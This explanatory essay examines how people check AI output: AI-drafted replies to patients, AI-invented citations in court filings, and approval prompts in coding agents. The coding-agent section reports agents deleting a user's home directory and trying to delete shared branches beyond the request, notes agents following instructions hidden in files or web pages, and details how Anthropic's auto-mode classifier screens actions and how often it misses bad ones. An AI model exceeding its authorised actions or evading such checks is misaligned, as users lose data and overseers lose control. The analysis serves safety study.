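Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health, including a comparison group of 70. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

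*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 staff at a New York health system, did find that drafts cut the turnaround time of a message by 6.76%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts that at about 20 seconds. But staff used only 19% of the drafts, so they rejected about four for every one they used. If reading and rejecting a draft takes five seconds, rejecting four takes up the 20 seconds saved.

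The New York software also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Many of those messages presumably needed no answer. Software that could recognise them would save staff some reading without anyone having to trust a draft.

Longer drafts also take longer to fix. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system, which found that AI drafts introduced errors and unnecessary details for doctors to edit out. The researchers' drafting method cut the editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026). They appear to have estimated the editing by comparing drafts with real replies, so timing doctors as they edit might give a different figure.

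Clinicians feel relieved by AI drafts even when the drafts save them little or no time, possibly because editing is less mentally taxing than writing, as Garcia and colleagues suggest. That would be a benefit, since burnout drives doctors out of the profession. But a doctor who edits a draft can skip working out what is wrong with the patient, which writing a reply from scratch requires. In Biro's simulation, 80% of the doctors said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and the same group missed most of the errors.

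The simulation may still exaggerate how many errors reach patients. In one of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Clinicians who discard a draft also discard its errors, so the number of errors that reach patients depends on which drafts they keep.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to have doctors form their own view before they see the machine's. This is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept what is on the screen, because a doctor who already has an answer should compare it with the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

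Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea with an AI system that gradually failed. Forty-eight physicians each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

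Half of the physicians saw the system's answer before they heard the recording. The other half heard the recording and answered first, then saw the system's answer and could change their own.

The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. They would have done better to accept every answer the system gave in the first block, and to ignore the system in each of the other three.

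The physicians who answered first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. But after seeing the system's answers, they changed enough correct answers to wrong ones that they scored only 52% in the last block, about what guessing would give. The physicians who saw the system's answer first scored 65%. That gap is little more than one recording in ten, and scores varied widely within both groups, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it is no evidence that answering first helps.

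The physicians who answered first also became less confident in their first answers from block to block, although those answers got no worse. Their trust in the system fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed some.

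Of the 48 participants, only 11 were experienced doctors, while 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students. Experience made no measurable difference, though 11 people are too few to settle the question. The participants also had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. Few real systems would go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

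The system's wrong answers probably caused most of the decline. Every physician heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could in principle explain the decline. The last block might also have confused people, because the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong. But the physicians' unaided first answers, given in the same session with the same mismatched pictures, did not get worse.

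Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to notice a failing system, because they can track its results across many patients. A small sample would have been enough here. A system that is 96% accurate has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting four or more of ten cases wrong, so anyone who compared its answers with confirmed diagnoses would have had strong grounds for suspicion after the second block. In practice, the confirmed diagnosis may arrive weeks later, but software could then make the comparison without relying on a doctor's impression.

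Cognitive forcing also suits drafted messages poorly, because a doctor who has already written her own reply has no use for a draft. She could instead answer one quick question before the draft appears, such as whether the patient needs care today. In the heart-sound study, though, physicians often abandoned a correct first answer once they saw a wrong one. The question would probably work better if marking a message as urgent kept the draft off the screen.

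### Which errors software could catch

The doctors in Biro's simulation had to look for a misspelled drug name and a child in danger in the same read-through. Software could have found the misspelling by checking the name against a list of drugs. The table below sorts common errors in drafts by what could catch them.

| Error in the draft | What could catch it | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, or another patient's details | Software that compares the draft with the record | Proposed |
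| Wrong date or test result | Software that compares the draft with the record | Proposed |
| Misspelled drug name | Software with a list of drugs | Proposed |
| Unsafe dose, or a drug the patient is allergic to | The rules that prescribing software uses | Tested on prescriptions, proposed for drafts |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Software with current guidelines, if someone updates them | Proposed |
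| Missed emergency | The doctor, perhaps with a flag from a second AI system | Second AI system tested on past drafts |
| Cold tone or missing context | The doctor | Second AI system tested on past drafts, with many false alarms about style |

Hospitals already have software that checks medication orders for dose errors and allergies, but it doesn't check messages to patients. Suppose an AI-drafted message tells a patient with kidney disease to take ibuprofen, which she can buy without a prescription. The doctor places no order, so the software that would have warned him about her kidneys never runs.

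To check the message, software would first have to find the drug and the dose in a sentence, which is harder than reading them from a form. For example, "Take half of what you took last week" contains no number, and "stop taking the ibuprofen" names the drug but should not set off a warning. Such a checker would therefore make errors of its own, and researchers do not appear to have published a test of one on AI-drafted replies.

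In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested a second AI system as the checker. They gave a language model the patient's message, the draft, information from the record, and up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. The model then looked for errors from a list of 59 types.

A physician independently reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, while the model flagged 36. This sample probably overstates the ordinary error rate, because the researchers deliberately drew half of it from drafts that their software had flagged. The model missed 42% of the individual errors the physician found, and the physician had not identified 56% of the errors the model reported. Without the past replies, the model missed 71% of the errors the physician found.

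The physician and the model also flagged different problems. The physician found clinical reasoning problems in 54 drafts, and the model found them in 36. The model reported communication problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician. It often flagged clear instructions as ambiguous, and it missed breaches of local procedures, some of which the clinic had never written down. The comparison relies on a single physician, and another might have judged the drafts differently.

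Chen and colleagues then ran the model on 1,570 drafts to compare those clinicians had used with those they had discarded. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Clinicians had mostly avoided drafts that failed to answer the question, greeted the patient by the wrong name or contained another patient's data. These faults are easy to see, and software could catch the last two by comparing the draft with the patient's record.

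Errors of omission were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. The largest increase, 1.1 percentage points, was in drafts that failed to send the patient for more urgent care. That is one or two messages among 132 drafts, and a model that makes many mistakes labeled the errors. But the pattern matches Biro's simulation, in which most doctors overlooked the blood clot and the ketoacidosis. A missing warning is harder to notice than a wrong name because the reader has to think of the warning herself.

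Hospitals could use both kinds of checker without adding to the alerts that doctors already ignore. Someone has to decide what to do when prescribing software flags an order, because the patient may need the drug. But if a checker flags a draft, the software can withhold it and the doctor can write the reply herself, as she already does for most messages. If the flag is a false alarm, she loses one draft that she would probably have discarded. Chen's model would have withheld 307 of the 1,570 drafts, or about one in five.

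Errors the checker misses would still reach the doctor, and she might read more quickly if she knew that software had already checked the draft. A hospital could measure this by planting a few errors in the drafts, such as a missed emergency, and counting how many the doctors catch. The hospital would have to stop any planted errors that doctors miss from reaching patients.

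## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Checking that a cited case exists is much easier than checking whether a reply to a patient misses an emergency, because courts publish their decisions and databases index them. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep submitting filings that cite cases invented by AI systems.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes how the claimant's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT instead. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023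 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database had grown to 2,184 cases by 10 October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November.

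The total includes every case since 2023, so it keeps rising even when courts find fewer new ones. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His 2,334 cases come from courts around the world over more than three years, while US federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025.

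Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. The drop between the second and third quarters was only 59. The numbers are also still high. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025.

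Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, all at Princeton, are less hopeful in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). They gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that were free to use between 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If each citation has the same independent chance of being false, a filing with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

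Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. But the newest model in the experiment was from late 2025, before the decline in Charlotin's figures began. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a later test of 20 models, the newest from late 2026, in which the new models almost never invented an academic source. Court decisions may be harder for them than academic papers, but the result supports Charlotin's explanation. People who keep using older models will still get invented cases.

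People without a lawyer account for most of the US cases. Vaquill AI counted 885 entries for them and 587 involving lawyers in a copy of the database from October 2026. People without a lawyer bring about 17% of federal civil cases, so they are heavily overrepresented, although the database also covers state courts. Many have no access to a commercial legal database and don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

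Lawyers have fewer excuses, but US entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Time pressure is a common explanation. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's check had worked, but it covered only the first draft.

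These figures cover only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many invented cases went unnoticed, and a misdescribed real case is harder to notice than an invented one.

### Checking one citation

A lawyer who checks a citation properly has to answer several questions about it. A brief in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado defamation case about the 2020 presidential election, shows how they differ. The jury had awarded punitive damages against a company called Frankspeech, and the claimant asked the judge to increase them. Frankspeech's lawyers replied that the 10th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, had recognised a jury's decision on the amount as final. With the companies' names shortened, their citation was:

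*Capital Solutions v. Konica Minolta*, 695 F. Supp. 2d 1149, 1154–56 (10th Cir. 2010).

The numbers mean that the decision starts on page 1149 of volume 695 of the Federal Supplement, second series, and that the relevant passage is on pages 1154 to 1156. The brackets give the court and the year.

The lawyers could first have looked up the volume and page in a database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool for this in CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. *Capital Solutions* is a real case and the volume and page are right, so a check for existence alone would have passed it. But the citation names the wrong court. The Federal Supplement publishes decisions of district courts, which rank below the appeals courts, and this one came from the district court in Kansas. Software could catch that mistake by comparing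 the court in the citation with the court in the database.

The next check is whether any quoted words appear in the decision. Software can do this too, if it has the full text. Frankspeech's sentence about the case contained no quotations, so this check would have found nothing wrong with it.

A lawyer also needs to know whether a later court has overturned the decision. Databases called citators record this. The established ones require a paid subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one. Nobody had appealed *Capital Solutions*, so no appeals court had reversed it.

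The remaining check is to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument, and *Capital Solutions* did not. The case was about a Kansas law under which a jury decides whether to allow punitive damages and a judge then sets the amount. The Kansas court held that the claimant was entitled to have the jury set the amount as well. It did not decide whether a judge may increase an award after the trial, which was the question in Colorado.

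Judge Nina Wang found both errors, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports. The mechanical checks, which are looking up the case, matching quotations and searching for later reversals, could have caught the wrong court. Only a reader would have caught the wrong argument, because deciding whether a case supports an argument is a judgement check.

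Reading the decision doesn't always settle the matter, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what it means. Other mistakes involve no false statement. Hicks cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client did not need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief could be correct, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would see the problem.

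### How well AI systems find planted errors

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems can do these checks. Their test set, LePhantomCite, contains 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before they could have used ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. They also added 300 descriptions of real cases, most of them wrong, that language models had written in an earlier study, and they checked each description by hand. The full set has 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them contain an error.

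The systems could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and look through their text. The table shows the share of planted errors they found. The first column of results comes from an early summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the other columns come from the revised paper.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5, early results | GPT-5, revised results | Claude Opus 4.8 |
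|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Cited an invented series of law reports | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Had a language model change what the case decided | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same case | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
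| All errors | – | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found every non-existent case, but these were probably easier to spot than the ones in real filings. The researchers invented the law report series as well as the numbers, so anyone with a list of real series could have caught them. A chatbot can produce a false citation with a real series and a believable volume and page.

Liu and colleagues blame the poor results for page references on missing data. The official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free databases often leave them out, so a system can find the right passage but not its page number. This is a serious obstacle, but it probably doesn't explain every miss. About a fifth of the decisions the systems opened had no page numbers or no usable text, but GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong page references and Opus 4.8 missed almost all of them.

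The systems also raised many false alarms. Of the passages GPT-5 flagged, 59% contained no error. The paper gives no false-positive rate for all correct citations, but GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the 132 real citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof that the case was invented.

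About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were genuine but missing from CourtListener. A simple lookup would produce about ten false alarms for a brief with 100 genuine citations. GPT-5 would reduce these to two or three by searching elsewhere, but it would raise other false alarms about quotations and content. If the brief also contained one invented case, the simple lookup would flag about eleven citations, and a clerk would have to check them all to find it.

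OpenAI released the GPT-5 version in this test in August 2025. Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model, Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for AI agents. Opus 4.8 found fewer errors, but only 24% of its flags were wrong, and it wrongly flagged about 11% of the citations missing from CourtListener. Because the two models ran in different software, the comparison does not show which is better. Both companies have since released newer models, which would probably do better.

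The software's checking was also limited. The researchers allowed it 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 used an average of 15, even though the typical excerpt had only two citations. Running out of steps caused more than a third of its misses. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations, which would take thousands of steps at that rate. But software steps cost much less than a lawyer's time, and GPT-5 wasted some of them by repeating searches that had already failed.

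In the process, GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs years earlier. One brief misquoted a court decision's "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all". Most of the mistakes were harmless, but several lawyers and a court had presumably missed them.

### Does a software check count?

Judges disagree about how much credit a lawyer deserves for checking citations with software. In *Williams v. Honl*, in April 2026, an Oregon appeals court wrote that having AI write a brief and then merely checking its citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes two federal decisions from August that take a similar view.

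In *Smith v. Polk County*, a North Carolina lawyer filed invented quotations. She told the court that she ran her briefs through a LexisNexis checking program and fixed any error that looked "alarming". The court's standing order required a lawyer, or a paralegal working for one, to verify the citations, and the judge ruled that running the program did not satisfy it. He let her off with a warning because she had accepted responsibility.

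The lawyer in *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*, in Connecticut, had been more careful. He wrote his brief himself, then asked Claude, ChatGPT and a paid legal tool for more arguments and cases. He knew that AI invents cases, so he checked in Lexis that each one existed and was still good law. But he did not adequately check the quotations or page references, and some of the quotations were false. The court held that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite, and that a signature certifies "human diligence, not mechanical output". It fined him $3,500 and referred him to a grievance committee.

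In *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026, the 7th Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, reminded lawyers that checking citations and quotations is "easier now than ever", because they can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis. An earlier post by Berman discusses this case alongside the Oregon decision.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The 7th Circuit was discussing the accuracy of citations and quotations, which software can largely check. The Oregon court was discussing whether a lawyer has thought about the argument, and software can't establish that. A lawyer could satisfy both courts by running the software and then reading the cases.

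The facts of *Barteca* also support using both more software and more reading. The court found wrong citations, quotations that did not exist and misstatements of the law. A program that compared the quotations with the decisions would probably have found most of the false ones, but someone had to read the cases to find the misstatements.

There are still good reasons to require the lawyer to check citations herself. She has to open a case to confirm by hand that it exists, which makes her more likely to read it. A clean report from a program may also persuade her that the brief is sound when the program has checked only the citations. Legal software also makes mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found false answers in 17% to 33% of responses from AI research tools sold to lawyers. Those tools answer legal questions rather than check citations,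 but a busy lawyer may trust both kinds equally because they come from the same companies.

### Certification rules

The 10th Circuit has adopted the strictest rule of any federal appeals court. In February 2026 it rejected an asylum appeal in which a lawyer cited an invented case. The government's lawyers discovered that the case was fictional, and the judges then searched for any similar case he might have meant, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026). The judges warned the lawyer but did not punish him.

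From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in that court will certify that a human has independently verified it. That person must have checked that the cited authorities exist, that citations and quotations are accurate, that each authority supports the point, and that the filing complies with the court's rules and ethical duties (Baker Botts, *Every Cite, Every Time*, 2026). The court may strike a filing that breaks the rule, treat the affected argument as abandoned or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose fines (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026).

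The court's first proposal covered only documents prepared with AI. The final rule covers every filing, so judges don't have to work out whether a lawyer used AI. Texas has provisionally approved a narrower rule. A signature would confirm that citations, quotations and descriptions of decisions are not fabricated, but not that a case supports the argument.

In 2024, the 5th Circuit decided against adopting a certification rule because lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. In federal trial courts, for example, lawyers who sign a filing promise under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) points out that the 5th Circuit's notice originally mistakenly cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals. No evidence suggests that AI caused the error. The article supports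 certification because it gives filers a specific list of checks, but says that nobody has shown that certification works.

The record so far is not encouraging. By the end of 2025, at least 300 judges had issued orders on AI in filings, yet cases of invented citations had kept rising. The National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) argues that certificates "change paperwork, not practice". The number of cases has since fallen, and the orders may have contributed, but nobody appears to have compared courts with and without them. At least one judge has withdrawn his order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. In *Smith v. Polk County*, the lawyer forgot to file the certificate.

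*Coomer v. Lindell* shows that making a lawyer responsible for citations does not ensure that anyone checks them. Before the trial, the defence team filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. The judge asked one of the lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff, whether he had checked them after using AI. He replied, "I personally did not check it. I am responsible for it not being checked," according to the sanctions order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025). He had left the checking to a colleague. The judge fined each of them $3,000.

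The *Capital Solutions* citation came after those fines. Kachouroff said he had checked the citations this time and had used no AI except Westlaw. Wang doubted that human error was the whole explanation and imposed another $5,000 in sanctions (The Volokh Conspiracy, *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*, 2026). She had already written that her earlier sanctions seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact".

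A certificate does not give a lawyer any more time to check citations. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and each takes ten minutes to check and read. Checking them all would take five hours, or $1,500 at $300 an hour. Assume the brief has a one in five chance of containing an invented case, and that the court or the other side would notice it half the time. The median penalty in Vaquill AI's count, among entries with a dollar figure, was $3,000. The average fine the lawyer avoids by checking is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $300, a fifth of the cost of the check.

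Most lawyers also care about their clients and their reputations, so their real incentive to check is stronger than this. The 10th Circuit's penalties strengthen it further, since a client can lose an appeal. But lowering the cost of checking may work better than raising the penalty. If software can look up all 30 citations in five minutes, the check takes $25 of the lawyer's time, and even a small fine would justify it.

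Certification rules therefore mostly determine who is to blame. They could still spare the judge and the other side from checking citations by getting the filer to do it. Unlike a doctor with a full inbox, a lawyer largely controls how much there is to check. If she has to read every case she cites, she may decide to cite 12 instead of 30. People without a lawyer can also choose to cite fewer cases, but many can't afford the databases they need to check them.

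### Links and screening

Courts could also make checking part of the filing process. *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* proposes that every citation in an electronic filing link to its source in an official repository or a well-known database. A lawyer who tries to link to an invented case will find no source. The links also let the judge open each case with one click. The commercial courts of New York State have had a similar rule since 2020, though it requires links only to documents in the court's own files and lets judges decide whether to require them for legal authorities.

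The proposal would not prevent most citation errors. Its model rule exempts people without a lawyer, who account for about 59% of the US cases. It also does little about real cases that filers misquote or misdescribe. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations. If lawyers make the same mix of errors as everyone else, a rule that covers only lawyers and stops only invented cases would prevent roughly one error in five, which would still be worthwhile for a rule that imposes so small a burden.

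Liu and colleagues suggest that courts check citations automatically when a document arrives, or just before. This could cover everyone who files, including people who have no other way to verify a citation. Courts would not have to build the check from scratch, because Free Law Project already offers software developers a service that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener.

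The main difficulty is false alarms. A court that rejected every filing with a citation missing from CourtListener would reject many honest filings. It could instead send the filer a list of the citations it could not find and ask for a link or a copy of each. A lawyer who cited a real but obscure case could do this in a few minutes, and a filer who cited an invented case would learn about it before a judge did. Court staff would then have to look only at the citations that filers failed to document.

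An order of the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel already gives people 14 days to replace a filing that the panel strikes because AI has apparently made it inaccurate. But someone at the panel has to find the inaccuracy first, and screening could do part of that work.

Better free databases would help with both links and screening. The free site CanLII carries judgments from every court in Canada, and one tribunal said that a simple search there is enough to check for an invented case. But CanLII does not let AI agents search it automatically. American court decisions are in the public domain, but the federal courts charge by the page for their records, and a commercial search can cost up to $100.

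### The load on judges

Even if filings contained no invented cases, AI would still have created other work for courts. Judges told Law360 in December 2026 that people without a lawyer now file more documents, and longer ones. Wilson, a Washington state judge, used to see one or two motions from such a person, but "now they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes," she said.

The trend is the same in federal courts, where people without a lawyer, not counting prisoners, filed 62% more cases in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2019. In New Jersey, their filings in the first eleven months of 2026 were more than 80% above the 2024 level, while the number of judges and staff stayed the same. Two doctoral students, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, also found that by 2025 the number of documents and other entries in the first six months of such a case had more than doubled from the level before AI became common.

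AI is probably not the only cause of the 62% rise in filings. Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints for AI-written text and found it in almost none from before late 2022 and in 18% of those from early 2026. A 62% rise means that about 38% of current filings are additional. So even if nobody would have filed the AI-written complaints without AI, they would account for only about half of the rise. AI's effect could be larger, because detection software misses some AI text and a chatbot can encourage someone to sue without writing the complaint.

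Some of these filings are beneficial because people who could never afford a lawyer can now bring a claim that a judge can read, and some of their claims have merit. James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in Washington, DC, said that AI had made such filings somewhat more coherent, though at times longer and more convoluted. He had seen invented cases only from lawyers.

But a judge has to read a weak argument before she can reject it, and a citation checker can't do that for her. Wilson described a document, which she believed a chatbot had written, that cited and described the law accurately, but none of that law was relevant to the case. The document would have passed a database lookup, a quotation match and a search for later reversals, and she still had to read it and explain to the person who filed it why it did not help. She said she would rather have two or three pages on who the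 person is, what they want and why she should grant it. Courts could ask for that on a form, before any legal argument, and many people could fill it in without citing cases.

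## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent writes and changes software for its user. It combines a language model with tools that read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model chooses a command, receives the result and chooses the next one, sometimes hundreds of times before the task is complete. A command takes effect as soon as it runs, unlike an AI-drafted reply to a patient, which does nothing until a doctor sends it. Anyone who wants to check a command therefore has to do so before it runs.

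Agents usually run with all of the user's access rights, so they can delete or send anything the user could. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 158 the agent did confirmed harm, and in another 49 someone demonstrated an attack. Among the reports that described whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. People mostly post such reports after something goes wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misuse files.

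Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. It might also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

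The usual safeguard is a prompt that shows the user the next command and waits for approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. They note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts.

### How people answer the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it changed a file or ran most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of the individual requests.

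Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so someone who read every prompt closely would still approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't prove that people are careless, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are.

People's settings are stronger evidence, because many users have removed the check altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Some of these rules are narrow, but others approve any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, and a Python program can delete files or contact a server. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules about as broad. This means nearly half of active users had given blanket approval if the percentages are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are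 shares of only the users with rules. One in four interactive sessions also began with the prompts switched off.

Many users admit they pay little attention to approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, which fits approval fatigue. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

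Still, 76.6% of the 107 said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true level of attention may be lower.

Reading every prompt carefully would not solve the problem either, because a prompt shows a command but not its effects. The prompt for running a setup script, for example, gives the script's name but none of its code. Even the command for a simple edit can be hard to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrapped the edit in several lines of error handling. In 31 of their 290 reports, an uninformative prompt contributed to the reported problem, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

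### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with automatic decisions. It first checks each action against a list of safe actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also applies the user's own rules, but suspends any it recognises as broad enough to approve almost anything.

Next, auto mode allows all edits to files inside the project folder. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which records every change and lets them review and reverse it. This folder check and the list of safe actions are both mechanical.

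Everything else, including most shell commands and any change outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action. A fast filter first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. It has to judge whether the user authorised the action, so Anthropic has automated a check that requires judgement as well as the mechanical ones.

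The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate program scans those files and pages and adds a warning for the agent if they look suspicious.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

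Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions in March:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | With reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Bad action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Bad action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

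The reasoning step examines only the actions the filter has flagged. It can cancel a block but can't add one, so it can only lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate. It cut false positives among the 10,000 ordinary actions from about 850 to 40, but raised the number of bad actions allowed from three or four to about nine out of 52.

Anthropic accepted the extra misses because false alarms would have brought the approval prompts back. At a rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 actions, and the user would have to approve commands again. At 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 actions.

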